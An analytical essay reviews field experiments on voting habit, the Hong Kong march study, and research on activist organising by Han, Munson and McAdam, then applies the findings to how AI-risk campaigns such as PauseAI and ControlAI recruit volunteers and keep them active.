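Petition records can show that someone signed 20 times, but not whether the first signature led to the other 19. Researchers can answer this kind of question about voting, because American states keep public lists of who voted and experiments have randomly selected people to urge to vote. If people who voted only because they were urged to are still more likely to vote a year later, their first vote was probably part of the reason. These experiments and a similar one on a protest march in Hong Kong are the strongest evidence that one political act leads to another.

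### A knock on the door in New Haven

Gerber, Green and Shachar, in *Voting may be habit forming* (2003), studied 25,200 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut. Before the November 1998 election, they randomly assigned 4,950 people to receive a visit from a canvasser and 12,635 to receive up to three postcards urging them to vote. They then looked up who voted that year and who voted in the 1999 city elections. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, summarises the main results in *Voting and Habit Formation in the United States*.

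Assigning people to a visit raised turnout in 1998 from 48.1 to 51.1 percent, or by 30 voters per 1,000 people. Nobody can identify those 30, because another 481 would have voted without a visit, but the researchers could still estimate how voting affected the 30.

The 1,000 people are of three kinds: those who would vote in 1998 with or without a visit, those who would stay home either way, and the 30 who would vote only if visited. Because assignment was random, the group without visits contains about the same number of each kind. The visit did not change whether the first two kinds voted in 1998. If it had no other lasting effect on them, they should have voted at the same rate in both groups in 1999, so any difference between the groups that year must come from the 30.

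In 1999, turnout was 1.1 points higher in the canvassed group, or 11 voters in every 1,000. The effect of having voted is then:

*effect of the first vote = difference in turnout at the second election ÷ difference in turnout at the first*

This gives 11 ÷ 30, or 37 percent. If 10 of the 30 would have voted in 1999 without having voted in 1998, about 21 voted in 1999 after voting in 1998.

The calculation assumes that the visit affected the second election only by getting people to vote in the first. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Supplementary Information to Is Voting Habit Forming?*, call this the exclusion restriction. Small violations matter a lot because the formula attributes every extra vote in 1999 to a small group. Suppose the conversation with the canvasser led five people who had stayed at home in 1998 to vote in 1999. The formula would attribute their votes to the 30 and overstate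 the effect by 17 points. The calculation also assumes that nobody who had planned to vote stayed at home because the canvasser annoyed them.

The postcard results show that the New Haven numbers are imprecise. Three postcards raised turnout by 1.5 points in 1998 and 1.9 points in 1999, which would mean that voting in 1998 raised the chance of voting in 1999 by an impossible 127 percentage points. Either chance distorted the figures or the postcards affected the 1999 vote directly. The canvassing result is also uncertain, since chance alone could produce a gap of 1.1 points between groups of this size. In addition, J-PAL describes the 1.1 points as the effect of being visited, not of being assigned to a visit, and canvassers never reach everyone on their list. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, an overview of this research, puts the effect of an actual visit on 1998 turnout at 8.4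 points. If the 1.1 points also refer to actual visits, the effect of voting was only 13 points.

Combining data from the visits and postcards, Gerber and colleagues estimated that voting in 1998 raised the chance of voting in 1999 by 46.7 percentage points, from 16.6 to 63.3 percent. The effect is large, but the estimate comes from one city and one pair of elections.

### Millions of voters

Coppock and Green (2016), in *Is Voting Habit Forming?*, followed up three much larger experiments in which researchers had posted letters to voters. They chose large experiments to reduce a selection bias. Researchers who follow up only the campaigns that seemed to work will pick some in which the contacted group happened to contain more keen voters, who would have kept voting more often anyway.

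The earliest experiment included 180,002 households in Michigan before the August 2006 primary, an election in which parties choose their candidates and few people vote. Some households got a letter about civic duty, which raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Others got a letter listing their own and their neighbours' voting records, with a promise to send an updated list after the election, and this raised turnout by 8.3 points. The table shows what happened later to people who voted in August 2006 only because of a letter.

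| Later election | Would have voted anyway | Effect of having voted in August 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006, general | 85–94% | +10.8 points |
| January 2008, presidential primary | 19–36% | +14.2 |
| August 2008, primary | 27–40% | +13.5 |
| November 2008, general | 91–100% | +0.9 |
| August 2010, primary | 42–47% | +12.6 |
| November 2010, general | 77–99% | +4.3 |
| February 2012, presidential primary | 33–45% | +7.3 |
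| August 2012, primary | 29–47% | +8.9 |
| November 2012, general | 81–95% | +1.1 |

Six years later, the effect on August primaries was still statistically significant. The effect on general elections after 2006 was not, and Coppock and Green conclude that people get used to voting in a particular kind of election. A simpler explanation for at least some of the difference may be that nearly all of these people would have voted in November anyway (middle column), so an earlier vote could hardly make them more likely to.

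The effects in the other two experiments were larger but less certain. Voting in a Michigan city election in 2007 made people 34 percentage points more likely to vote in a primary two months later, but there was no consistent effect after 2008. Voting in a special election for Congress in Illinois in April 2009 made people 40 percentage points more likely to vote in April 2011.

Coppock and Green also compared people who turned 18 just before the 2008 election, and so could vote in it, with people who turned 18 a few days too late. There is little reason to expect the two groups to differ in any other way. Across the states they studied, voting in 2008 made young people 9 percentage points more likely to vote in 2010 and 12 points more likely to vote in 2012. In Missouri, for example, it raised 2010 turnout from 15.4 to 24.4 percent among those who had voted in 2008 only because they were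 old enough.

The average effect across general elections was about 10 points, much less than in New Haven. Coppock and Green calculate that getting 100 extra people to vote produces about 50 more votes over the next five federal elections. They also report that the effect hardly fades with time. Their best estimate is a loss of 0.8 points per decade, but the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so the effect could be halving every decade.

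Some of the long-term estimates are too large to believe. One implies that voting in 1998 made people 99 percentage points more likely to vote in 2012. The records may be missing some early votes from people who later moved between states, which would make the measured difference in early voting too small and the estimate, which divides by it, too large. Being old enough to vote may also have affected later voting among people who didn't vote the first time, perhaps because someone helped them register.

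A study in a Californian farming town found no effect, though the study was small, and a letter that raised turnout in a California primary did not raise it in the general election that followed. Researchers also disagree about which elections create the habit. *Early voting experiences and habit formation*, a more recent paper, notes that Marc Meredith found lasting effects in California from voting in a presidential election but none from being old enough to vote in the 2002 midterms, which conflicts with Coppock and Green's results. Meredith's explanation is that the few 18-year-olds who vote in midterms are so keen that they would vote later anyway.

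Missing one election also seems to make people less likely to vote in the next. When a local religious festival in Mexico lowers turnout at one election, turnout is also lower at the next. If the same is true of campaigns, supporters who don't hear from a campaign for a few months could be less likely to act even after it contacts them again.

### Paying students to count a crowd

Until Hong Kong's national security law of 2020, many residents marched every 1 July to demand political rights. The marches of 2017 and 2018 were legal and peaceful, and each drew around 50,000 people. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) used these marches to test whether students who attended the first because of an experimental incentive would return a year later without an incentive.

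The researchers offered a random 45 percent of participants HK$350 (about US$45) to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march, because paying people simply to protest would probably have attracted students unlike ordinary protesters. The task took five minutes but had to be done at the march. Another 20 percent received a similar offer to report on crowding in metro stations the following weekend, in case earning the money affected people's later answers. The rest received no offer. The metro group marched about as often as the group with no offer, so the researchers combined the two for comparison.

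Among the 849 students with complete data, 1.2 percent of the comparison group attended in 2017, and the offer raised attendance by 10.6 percentage points. In 2018, when nobody received an offer, attendance was still 5.0 points higher among students who had received one the year before. By the New Haven formula (5.0 ÷ 10.6), attending the first march made students about 47 points more likely to attend the second.

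That is close to the rate in years without an experiment, when between 24 and 43 percent of students who marched one July marched again the next. Students who march unprompted should be keener than students who go because of a payment, so it is surprising that they didn't return more often. The experimental figure may be too high, because it depends on about 40 extra marchers in 2017 and about 19 in 2018.

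Bursztyn and colleagues also varied how many of a student's peers received the offer. They sorted participants into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and randomly chose what share of each group to invite.

| Share of the group that received the offer | Effect on attendance in 2017 | Effect on attendance in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | +13.3 points | −3.3 points |
| 50% | +10.5 | +2.9 |
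| 75% | +10.5 | +8.4 |

In 2017 the offer worked about equally well in all the groups. In 2018 it still had a positive effect only in groups where at least half the students had received it. Students who hadn't received the offer were no more likely to march in 2018 if many of their peers had received it. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore think that attending with peers in 2017 was crucial.

This conclusion rests on very small numbers. In the 1 percent groups, the researchers invited one student or none, so the top row covers at most about 20 invited students, of whom perhaps two or three marched. The difference between the 50 and 75 percent groups involves more students, but its statistical significance is only borderline.

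It is also unclear who the companions were. The average group had about nine students in the study. Even in groups where three quarters of them received the offer, only about one in nine of those offered went, so a typical group sent one marcher or none. Few students can have marched with many others from the study. Some may have marched with one classmate, and others may have talked about the march with classmates who received the offer but stayed home.

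### Why people came back

The simplest explanation for the voting results, that campaigns pay more attention to people who voted last time, doesn't seem to fully explain them. This matters to organisers because, if the explanation were right, the lasting effect would come from their own follow-up. New Haven had little campaigning and no significant door-to-door canvassing in either year. In Wisconsin, researchers sent letters that raised turnout in June 2012, then checked a campaign's contact records for that autumn. People assigned to receive the letter were 8.1 percentage points more likely to get campaign post, but hardly any more likely to get a phone call and slightly less likely to get a visit. Post raises turnout much less than personal contact does. Coppock and Green also found effects in states that presidential campaigns mostly ignore, though the effects were about 3 points larger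 in closely fought states.

People might also keep voting because they remember an unsettling letter about their neighbours. Researchers tested this by sending some recipients in the 2007 Michigan experiment a reminder a year later, with their updated voting record. The reminder raised turnout in 2008 by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If a fresh reminder did so little, the memory of the first letter is unlikely to explain voting years afterwards.

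That leaves a change in the voters themselves. Voting once may make it easier to vote again, because people know where to go and how the ballot works, or it may make them more interested in elections. *Experiments and eligibility cutoffs show that voting is habit forming* (Coppock 2015) lists both as questions for future research. "Habit" therefore names the pattern that remains after researchers have ruled out the main outside causes, and they don't yet know what produces it.

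According to self-perception theory, people who vote once begin to see themselves as voters. None of these experiments measured how people saw themselves, but the Michigan letters allow an indirect test. An outside reason for acting should weaken self-perception, as payment does, and a threat to show the neighbours your voting record is a strong outside reason. Yet people who voted because of that letter were 12 points more likely to vote in the August primaries of 2008 and 2010. Either they forgot why they had first voted, or the lasting effect doesn't depend on self-image.

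The Hong Kong students also had an outside reason to attend, and on average the offer didn't make them more likely to say, a week before the 2018 march, that they planned to go. If it had led them to think of themselves as protesters, more of them would presumably have planned to go.

Changes in political opinion don't explain the students' return much better. Just after the 2017 march, students who had received the offer held slightly more anti-authoritarian views, by 0.13 standard deviations. The difference was smaller and no longer clear a year later, and it didn't follow the pattern of attendance across the groups. Their beliefs about Hong Kong's political future barely changed. Students who had received the offer did become more optimistic about other people's support for the movement if many others in their group had also received it. But in an earlier experiment at the same university,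 students were less likely to march when they expected more people to turn out, so this optimism may have kept some at home.

Bursztyn and colleagues think friendships are a better explanation. In the groups where at least half the students had the offer, those who had it were more likely than their classmates to report new or closer friendships with politically active people. In the 1 percent groups, they were less likely to. But the increase in friendships was somewhat larger in the 50 percent groups than in the 75 percent groups, while the effect on marching was much larger in the 75 percent groups. The researchers asked about friendships after the 2018 march, so some may have resulted from that march instead of being a reason for attending it.

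Friends could also help people follow through on their plans. Among students who planned to attend in 2018, more than 40 percent of those who received the offer in the 75 percent groups went, by far the highest rate in the study. They may have had someone to travel with, or someone who would notice if they didn't turn up. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that organisers who want lasting commitment "do that through social groups".

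The evidence suggests that people vote again out of some form of habit and protest again because of the company of others, though the evidence for the role of company is much weaker. This difference makes sense, because people usually vote alone but rarely go to a protest alone. Research on both voting and protest gives little support to the idea that people act again because of what they learned about themselves from the first act.

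### Does this apply to five-minute actions?

Voting and marching take more effort than a five-minute action. A voter may have to register, find the polling station and queue, and a marcher gives up much of a public holiday. If the second time is easier because people have learnt how to do something difficult, then sending a prepared email should do less to encourage later action, since there is hardly anything to learn. Requesting a meeting with a lawmaker should do more, because much of what puts people off is not knowing how it works.

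In all of these experiments, the second act was also about the same size as the first. They show that a voter becomes more likely to vote again, but not whether a voter becomes more likely to volunteer. Coppock and Green leave open whether the habit extends to volunteering or giving money. If the habit is specific to one kind of election, it would be optimistic to expect someone used to emailing lawmakers to start running meetings. The results are a better fit for repeated actions, such as a weekly task that stays much the same, which can still add up to sustained involvement.

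Elections and the Hong Kong marches also happen on fixed, well-publicised dates, so people don't need an organiser to tell them about the next one. A supporter of an AI risk campaign who is ready to act again may have nothing to do until the next email arrives.

The Hong Kong experiment suggests inviting friends or classmates together instead of one at a time. Most five-minute actions are solitary, and two people who send the same email may never learn about each other. Even a large event, like the march that MIRI's conditional pledge is meant to produce, might have little lasting effect on people who attend alone. A campaign could test this by sending a random half of newcomers an invitation for one person and the other half an invitation to bring two friends, then counting how many of the original newcomers in each group are still active a year later.

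Campaigns could also use the New Haven method to test whether acting once makes supporters more likely to act again, but they would need long mailing lists. Suppose a campaign emails a random half of its subscribers asking them to write to a lawmaker, and 2 percent of that half do. It then sends a second request to everyone, and having written makes people 10 points more likely to respond. If 2 percent of the other half respond to the second request, 2.2 percent of the first half would. The campaign would need about 81,000 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, so ControlAI's list of 180,000 subscribers is just long enough.

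## What organisations do after the first action

Two campaigns can collect the same number of signatures and end up with very different numbers of volunteers. Suppose one sends its signers another petition, while the other phones them, asks why they signed and invites them to help run a meeting. If the second campaign gets more volunteers, the calls may explain the difference, and its petition may have contributed little beyond the signers' phone numbers.

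The political scientist Hahrie Han would describe sending another petition as mobilising and the phone calls as the beginnings of organising. *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2015), a set of Scholars Strategy Network essays on Han's book of the same name, quotes her definition of mobilising as "strategies intended to activate people already motivated for action". Organising means building people's motivation and skills so that they can do more and lead others. Mobilisers make each request as easy as possible so that many people will say yes, while organisers give fewer people more responsibility than they can handle at first, then coach them until they can.

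Five-minute actions are a mobilising tool. Melissa Michelson points out that mobilising lets people choose the level of activism they are already comfortable with. If so, easy requests mostly sort people by how keen they already are, and any change in them has to come from what happens afterwards.

Han thinks the most successful groups do both. In an interview with Good Authority, Han gives the example of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, in which 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighbourhood teams and brought in 2.2 million volunteers, or about 73 for each leader. But Han also found that even very active groups struggled to keep developing people, because it is slow and there is always something quicker to do. Collecting 1,000 signatures, for example, used to take weeks and now takes one good email.

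### Busy chapters and quiet ones

Han's 2014 book compares 12 local chapters of two American associations, one that campaigns on the environment and one that gets doctors involved in health reform. The chapters formed six pairs. Both chapters in a pair worked on the same issue in similar communities and attracted similar people, but one was much better at getting people involved and keeping them. Han studied the chapters for two years.

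*What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, which summarises the book for effective altruism organisers, reports that all three busy environmental chapters combined politics with socialising, through dinners, happy hours and bike rides. None of the quiet chapters did. At one phone bank, volunteers spent the first 15 to 30 minutes chatting over snacks, and one who finished his calls early stayed to keep the others company. The busy chapters also let volunteers plan events.

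The quiet chapters relied more on tasks people could do alone, such as writing for a newsletter or posting on Facebook. One leader said a staff member gives activists tasks and "tells them what to do so that it's easy for them". MicroCommit's organisers also choose the weekly tasks, which users do alone.

In the doctors' association, a man Han calls Dale began by volunteering at a phone bank. Leaders then asked him to run one and taught him how. This looks like a successful ladder, but Dale started with much more than a five-minute action and got a lot of help with the next step.

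Pairing the chapters rules out some simple explanations, such as one town caring more about the environment than another, but it doesn't show that the dinners caused the involvement. According to the summary, quiet chapters held fewer events partly because too few people would have come to make a happy hour worthwhile, so some of the causation runs the other way. The numbers are also very small. If three of the six environmental chapters held social events for reasons unrelated to involvement, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that they were the three busy ones. Han compared many practices, so a coincidence of this kind wouldn't be very surprising.

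The sociologist Edward Walker, another of the essayists, wonders how much choice groups have between mobilising and organising. A few talented, experienced leaders may enable a chapter to coach newcomers. A chapter without such leaders may have no choice but to send emails, and telling it to organise wouldn't supply them.

### Changing only the follow-up

Han then ran three field experiments with a health reform group, randomly assigning members to different messages, which avoids most of these problems. *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (Han, 2016) reports that a more personal message made people more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings.

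In the first experiment, 3,750 members received one of three versions of an email asking them to sign a pledge in support of health reform. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee, 2020), a guide for campaigners, describes all three. The standard email asked whether members would "stand by and lose an unprecedented opportunity" to change how they cared for patients. The second added a paragraph thanking members for sharing their thoughts with the group in the past. The third repeated members' own words from an earlier survey.

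| Email | Signed the pledge |
|---|---|
| Standard request | 3.7% |
| With a reference to past contact | 8.9% |
| With the member's own words | 11.0% |

If the three groups were about the same size, the gap between the standard email and the other two is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between 8.9 and 11.0 percent could be due to chance, so a campaign might get most of the benefit without quoting anyone.

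The second experiment asked new members to recruit three other people with a petition. According to Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation*, members whose email mentioned that they were new were three times as likely to recruit others.

The third experiment is the most relevant to sustained involvement, because everyone in it had already come to one event and the group wanted them to come to another. Callers gave some people an ordinary invitation and asked others what they thought of the last event, what it had done for them and how the group could improve. Porter Magee reports that 1.4 percent of the first group attended the next event, compared with 11.0 percent of the second. Commons Library gives the figures as 12.5 and 42 percent.

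The figures may differ because the lower ones count everyone on the callers' lists, while the higher ones count only a smaller group, such as people who answered the phone or promised to come. That group would then be about 11 percent of one list and 26 percent of the other (1.4 ÷ 12.5 and 11.0 ÷ 42). Groups selected at such different rates aren't comparable, so the lower figures would be the fairer test. The conversation raised attendance considerably on either set of figures, by about 10 percentage points on the lower and 30 on the higher.

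Everybody had taken the same first step, so the difference in attendance must come from what the group did next. But the first step could still have mattered. A small action may be useful mainly because it gives an organiser something to talk about. A caller can ask what somebody thought of the last event only if they went to it, and an email can thank people for their views only if they have given some.

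A campaign could test this by randomising both steps. It would ask half its newcomers to sign a petition. Later it would invite everyone to a meeting, sending half of each group an ordinary invitation and the other half a personal one. The personal invitations to people who had been asked to sign would mention the petition. If signing changes people by itself, the petition should raise attendance even among those who get the ordinary invitation. If signing only gives organisers something to mention when they follow up, the petition should raise attendance only among those who get a personal invitation.

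These experiments don't test organising in Han's full sense. Nobody was coached or given responsibility, and software can add a member's own words to thousands of emails at once. The Commons Library article warns that campaigners may treat such phrases as tricks for getting a better response without building a relationship. The experiments also measured only single acts, so they don't show whether people who come because of a warm phone call keep coming when the calls stop.

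Other experiments in Porter Magee's guide suggest that the content of a follow-up also matters. Adam Seth Levine and Cindy Kam found that letters describing a health group's future plans raised donations, while letters about its past successes did not. Levine and Reuben Kline sent climate emails to about 100,000 people, some of whom were also warned that climate change threatened their own health or food. The warnings made people more concerned but reduced petition signatures by 13 and 15 percent. That should worry campaigns whose main message is that AI could kill everyone, though a threat to all of humanity may affect people differently from a threat to their own health or food.

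### Joining before agreeing

The sociologist Ziad Munson found in *The Making of Pro-life Activists* that many American anti-abortion activists joined the movement because of a friend and came to believe in it later. According to Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, people often went to their first rally with a friend, roommate or relative, sometimes without really knowing what it was about.

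Munson took the life histories of 82 activists. *The Accidental Activists*, Shields's review of Munson's book, reports that only 13 percent were "self starters" who joined because of their convictions. Climate Advocacy Lab says that 23 percent were pro-choice at their first event and 20 percent were undecided, which together would be about 35 of the 82. Munson makes a slightly weaker claim, that almost one in four had held pro-choice beliefs at some point before joining. That includes people who had changed their minds before their first event. Many of the activists had also been at a turning point in their lives.

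Munson told Lehigh University that taking part also changed some activists' religious beliefs. Ordinary persuasion could account for this without self-perception, because the activists went to events full of people who held strong views and were happy to explain them.

The interviews have two weaknesses as evidence about causes. Activists were recalling how they felt years earlier, and a person who has changed sides may remember the change as more dramatic than it was. More importantly, Munson's figures have the same survivorship bias as surveys of people who work on AI safety, because they leave out anyone who went to one rally with a roommate and never went back. If one in 100 people who went to a rally with a roommate became an activist, an organiser might prefer to look for people who already agree.

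Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer largely avoids both problems. This 1964 civil rights project took mostly white students from northern universities to Mississippi to help register Black voters. Segregationists murdered three of its workers at the start. McAdam found the original application forms and compared 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 239 who withdrew.

Both groups strongly supported the project's aims, but those who went had more experience of civil rights work and closer ties to other participants. The forms had asked applicants to name people who should hear about their summer, so McAdam could identify many of these friendships from what the students wrote beforehand instead of relying on their memories 20 years later.

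McAdam's comparison begins with people who had all taken the same step, which makes it more informative than a study of participants alone. But the friendships weren't randomly assigned, so students with activist friends probably differed from the others in ways the application form didn't record. Some friends may also have decided together. The role of earlier civil rights work is just as ambiguous. Smaller actions may have prepared people for a larger one, or the same people may have been keen throughout.

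McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen later added that ties can also hold people back. Participation depended on support from the people closest to an applicant, and a worried parent could outweigh an enthusiastic friend. Someone who cares about AI risk may be held back in a similar way by colleagues who find the subject embarrassing.

Most newcomers to an AI risk group don't already have a friend there. *Relational Tactics and Trust in High-Risk Activism* (2024), a case study of the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020, found that people could also build trust during a movement and that they worked out ways to work with strangers. An organiser who can't recruit through existing friendships may therefore still be able to create new ones.

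### How PauseAI takes in newcomers

PauseAI tries to do this more than most AI risk groups. Besides its calls for newcomers, it has national and city groups and gives small grants to volunteers who want to run their own projects. In 2025, Ben and Severin, two organisers who looked for AI safety groups that people could join, judged PauseAI the best equipped to absorb new members. They found ControlAI's plans more convincing but thought it had only begun to build what it would need to take in many volunteers. They weren't neutral, as they had started running sessions on PauseAI's chat server, where people wrote to MPs together or practised explaining AI risk in mock conversations.

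PauseAI calls its growth strategy "recursive organising", meaning that organisers train other organisers, who then train more. In Germany, an experienced volunteer plans a new group's first event with local people, travels to their city and helps them hand out flyers. The group then joins a monthly call, and the national organisation tries to make sure it survives if its leader leaves.

The Australian group shows why such help might matter. One of its founders spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and got a meeting, but came away "confused and demoralised" after a staff member said AI policy was another department's job. The group now gives new volunteers sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can go with them to their first meeting. This is organising in Han's sense, because the group gives people a difficult task and helps them with it.

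How fast recursive organising can work depends on two numbers:

*organisers in six months = organisers now × (share who stay + new organisers trained by each)*

Suppose PauseAI had 50 organisers and 60 percent stayed from one half-year to the next. If every ten trained six more in that time, there would be about 104 after two years. If every ten trained only three, the number would fall to about 33, because the new organisers would not fully replace those who left.

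PauseAI hasn't published either number. It reports thousands of supporters and volunteers and a presence in more than 15 countries. About 300 people came to its London protest in February 2026, compared with a handful at its first protest in 2023. These figures show growth, but not how many people who join an introductory call are still active six months later. In mid-2026 PauseAI was still setting up a database to record its contacts with supporters. It also said that, although some national groups had room, newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in. If so, getting more people to sign a petition would do little for its volunteer numbers until it had more organisers.

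Individual stories show that some newcomers need very few steps. One software developer, already worried after listening to podcasts, watched a talk from a PauseAI conference in January 2026 and joined the chat server. The developer went to the next conference in February and had left work to volunteer full-time by March. The developer credits meeting others who shared the worry, which fits Han's account. But someone willing to give up a job within three months is not a typical newcomer.

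### Does AI safety need a mass movement?

PauseAI's leaders argued in 2026 that experts can persuade a politician that AI is dangerous, but that she still has little reason to act if the industry is lobbying her and her voters never mention the subject. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a Member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They don't think lists of signatures will provide it. In their view, people who only do an occasional small task soon lose momentum because they feel they are doing somebody else a favour.

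There is some evidence that politicians who agree with a campaign do little about it without pressure. A sceptic of ControlAI's work looked up five MPs who had signed its campaign statement and found only one speaking publicly about the dangers of superintelligence. Five is a tiny sample, and MPs can act in ways that a quick search won't find.

The opposing view is that AI risk work needs a few people with rare skills. AI safety research requires years of training, and by lgonza's estimates, briefings by ControlAI's staff were far better than supporters' emails at winning politicians' signatures. If so, another good lobbyist would achieve as much as many casual supporters. A clumsy volunteer could also waste a meeting that a professional would have used well.

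PauseAI's members reply that the professionals aren't there to take most of these meetings. One Australian director, a maths teacher with no political connections, agrees that 50 people close to politicians would do better but says those people aren't talking to politicians about AI risk in Australia. Most volunteers couldn't switch to technical research if they stopped campaigning, so their campaigning takes very little away from the field. Donations to PauseAI, however, could have paid a researcher or a lobbyist instead. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, so it can't have drawn much money away so far, but its leaders are asking for about ten times as much.

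As a movement grows, its demands may also change. The same director estimates that about half the people who join PauseAI are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Volunteers try to stick to extinction risk when they talk to politicians and journalists. At the London protest, however, one marcher who supports the group noticed that its speaker didn't mention extinction.

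Munson's findings suggest that people who come for other reasons may adopt the main concern later. PauseAI's leaders said this had happened in London, where people worried about present harms came to support a pause at a meeting after the march. The same marcher, who was at the meeting, disagreed. People sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, but the organisers had already chosen the demand for a pause, and as far as the marcher could tell, nobody changed their mind. Munson's activists had much longer than one afternoon, so neither account shows what would happen over a year.

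Another objection is that more skilled political operators could take over the movement. Critics cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government created to restrain the railways but which, on some accounts, the railways used against their competitors. AI companies could similarly support a "pause" that exempts their own safety research. PauseAI responds by asking for one specific thing, a binding international treaty, and by letting national groups use its name only while they keep to its principles. Those rules may control its own groups, but they can't stop a government from responding to public alarm with a weaker law.

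The studies of activists support recruiting through friends, but this could also make a movement politically narrow. In *Reaching Across the Aisle*, Page and Ruebeck (2025) ran experiments with 20,000 people, randomly pairing Democrats with other Americans. The Democrats were 27 percent more likely to invite a fellow Democrat than a Republican to email Congress about climate change, even when everyone involved believed humans were causing it. PauseAI wants support from across the political spectrum. If its volunteers mostly invite people like themselves, it will have to recruit strangers as some of its first members in other circles and give them the help that friends would otherwise provide.
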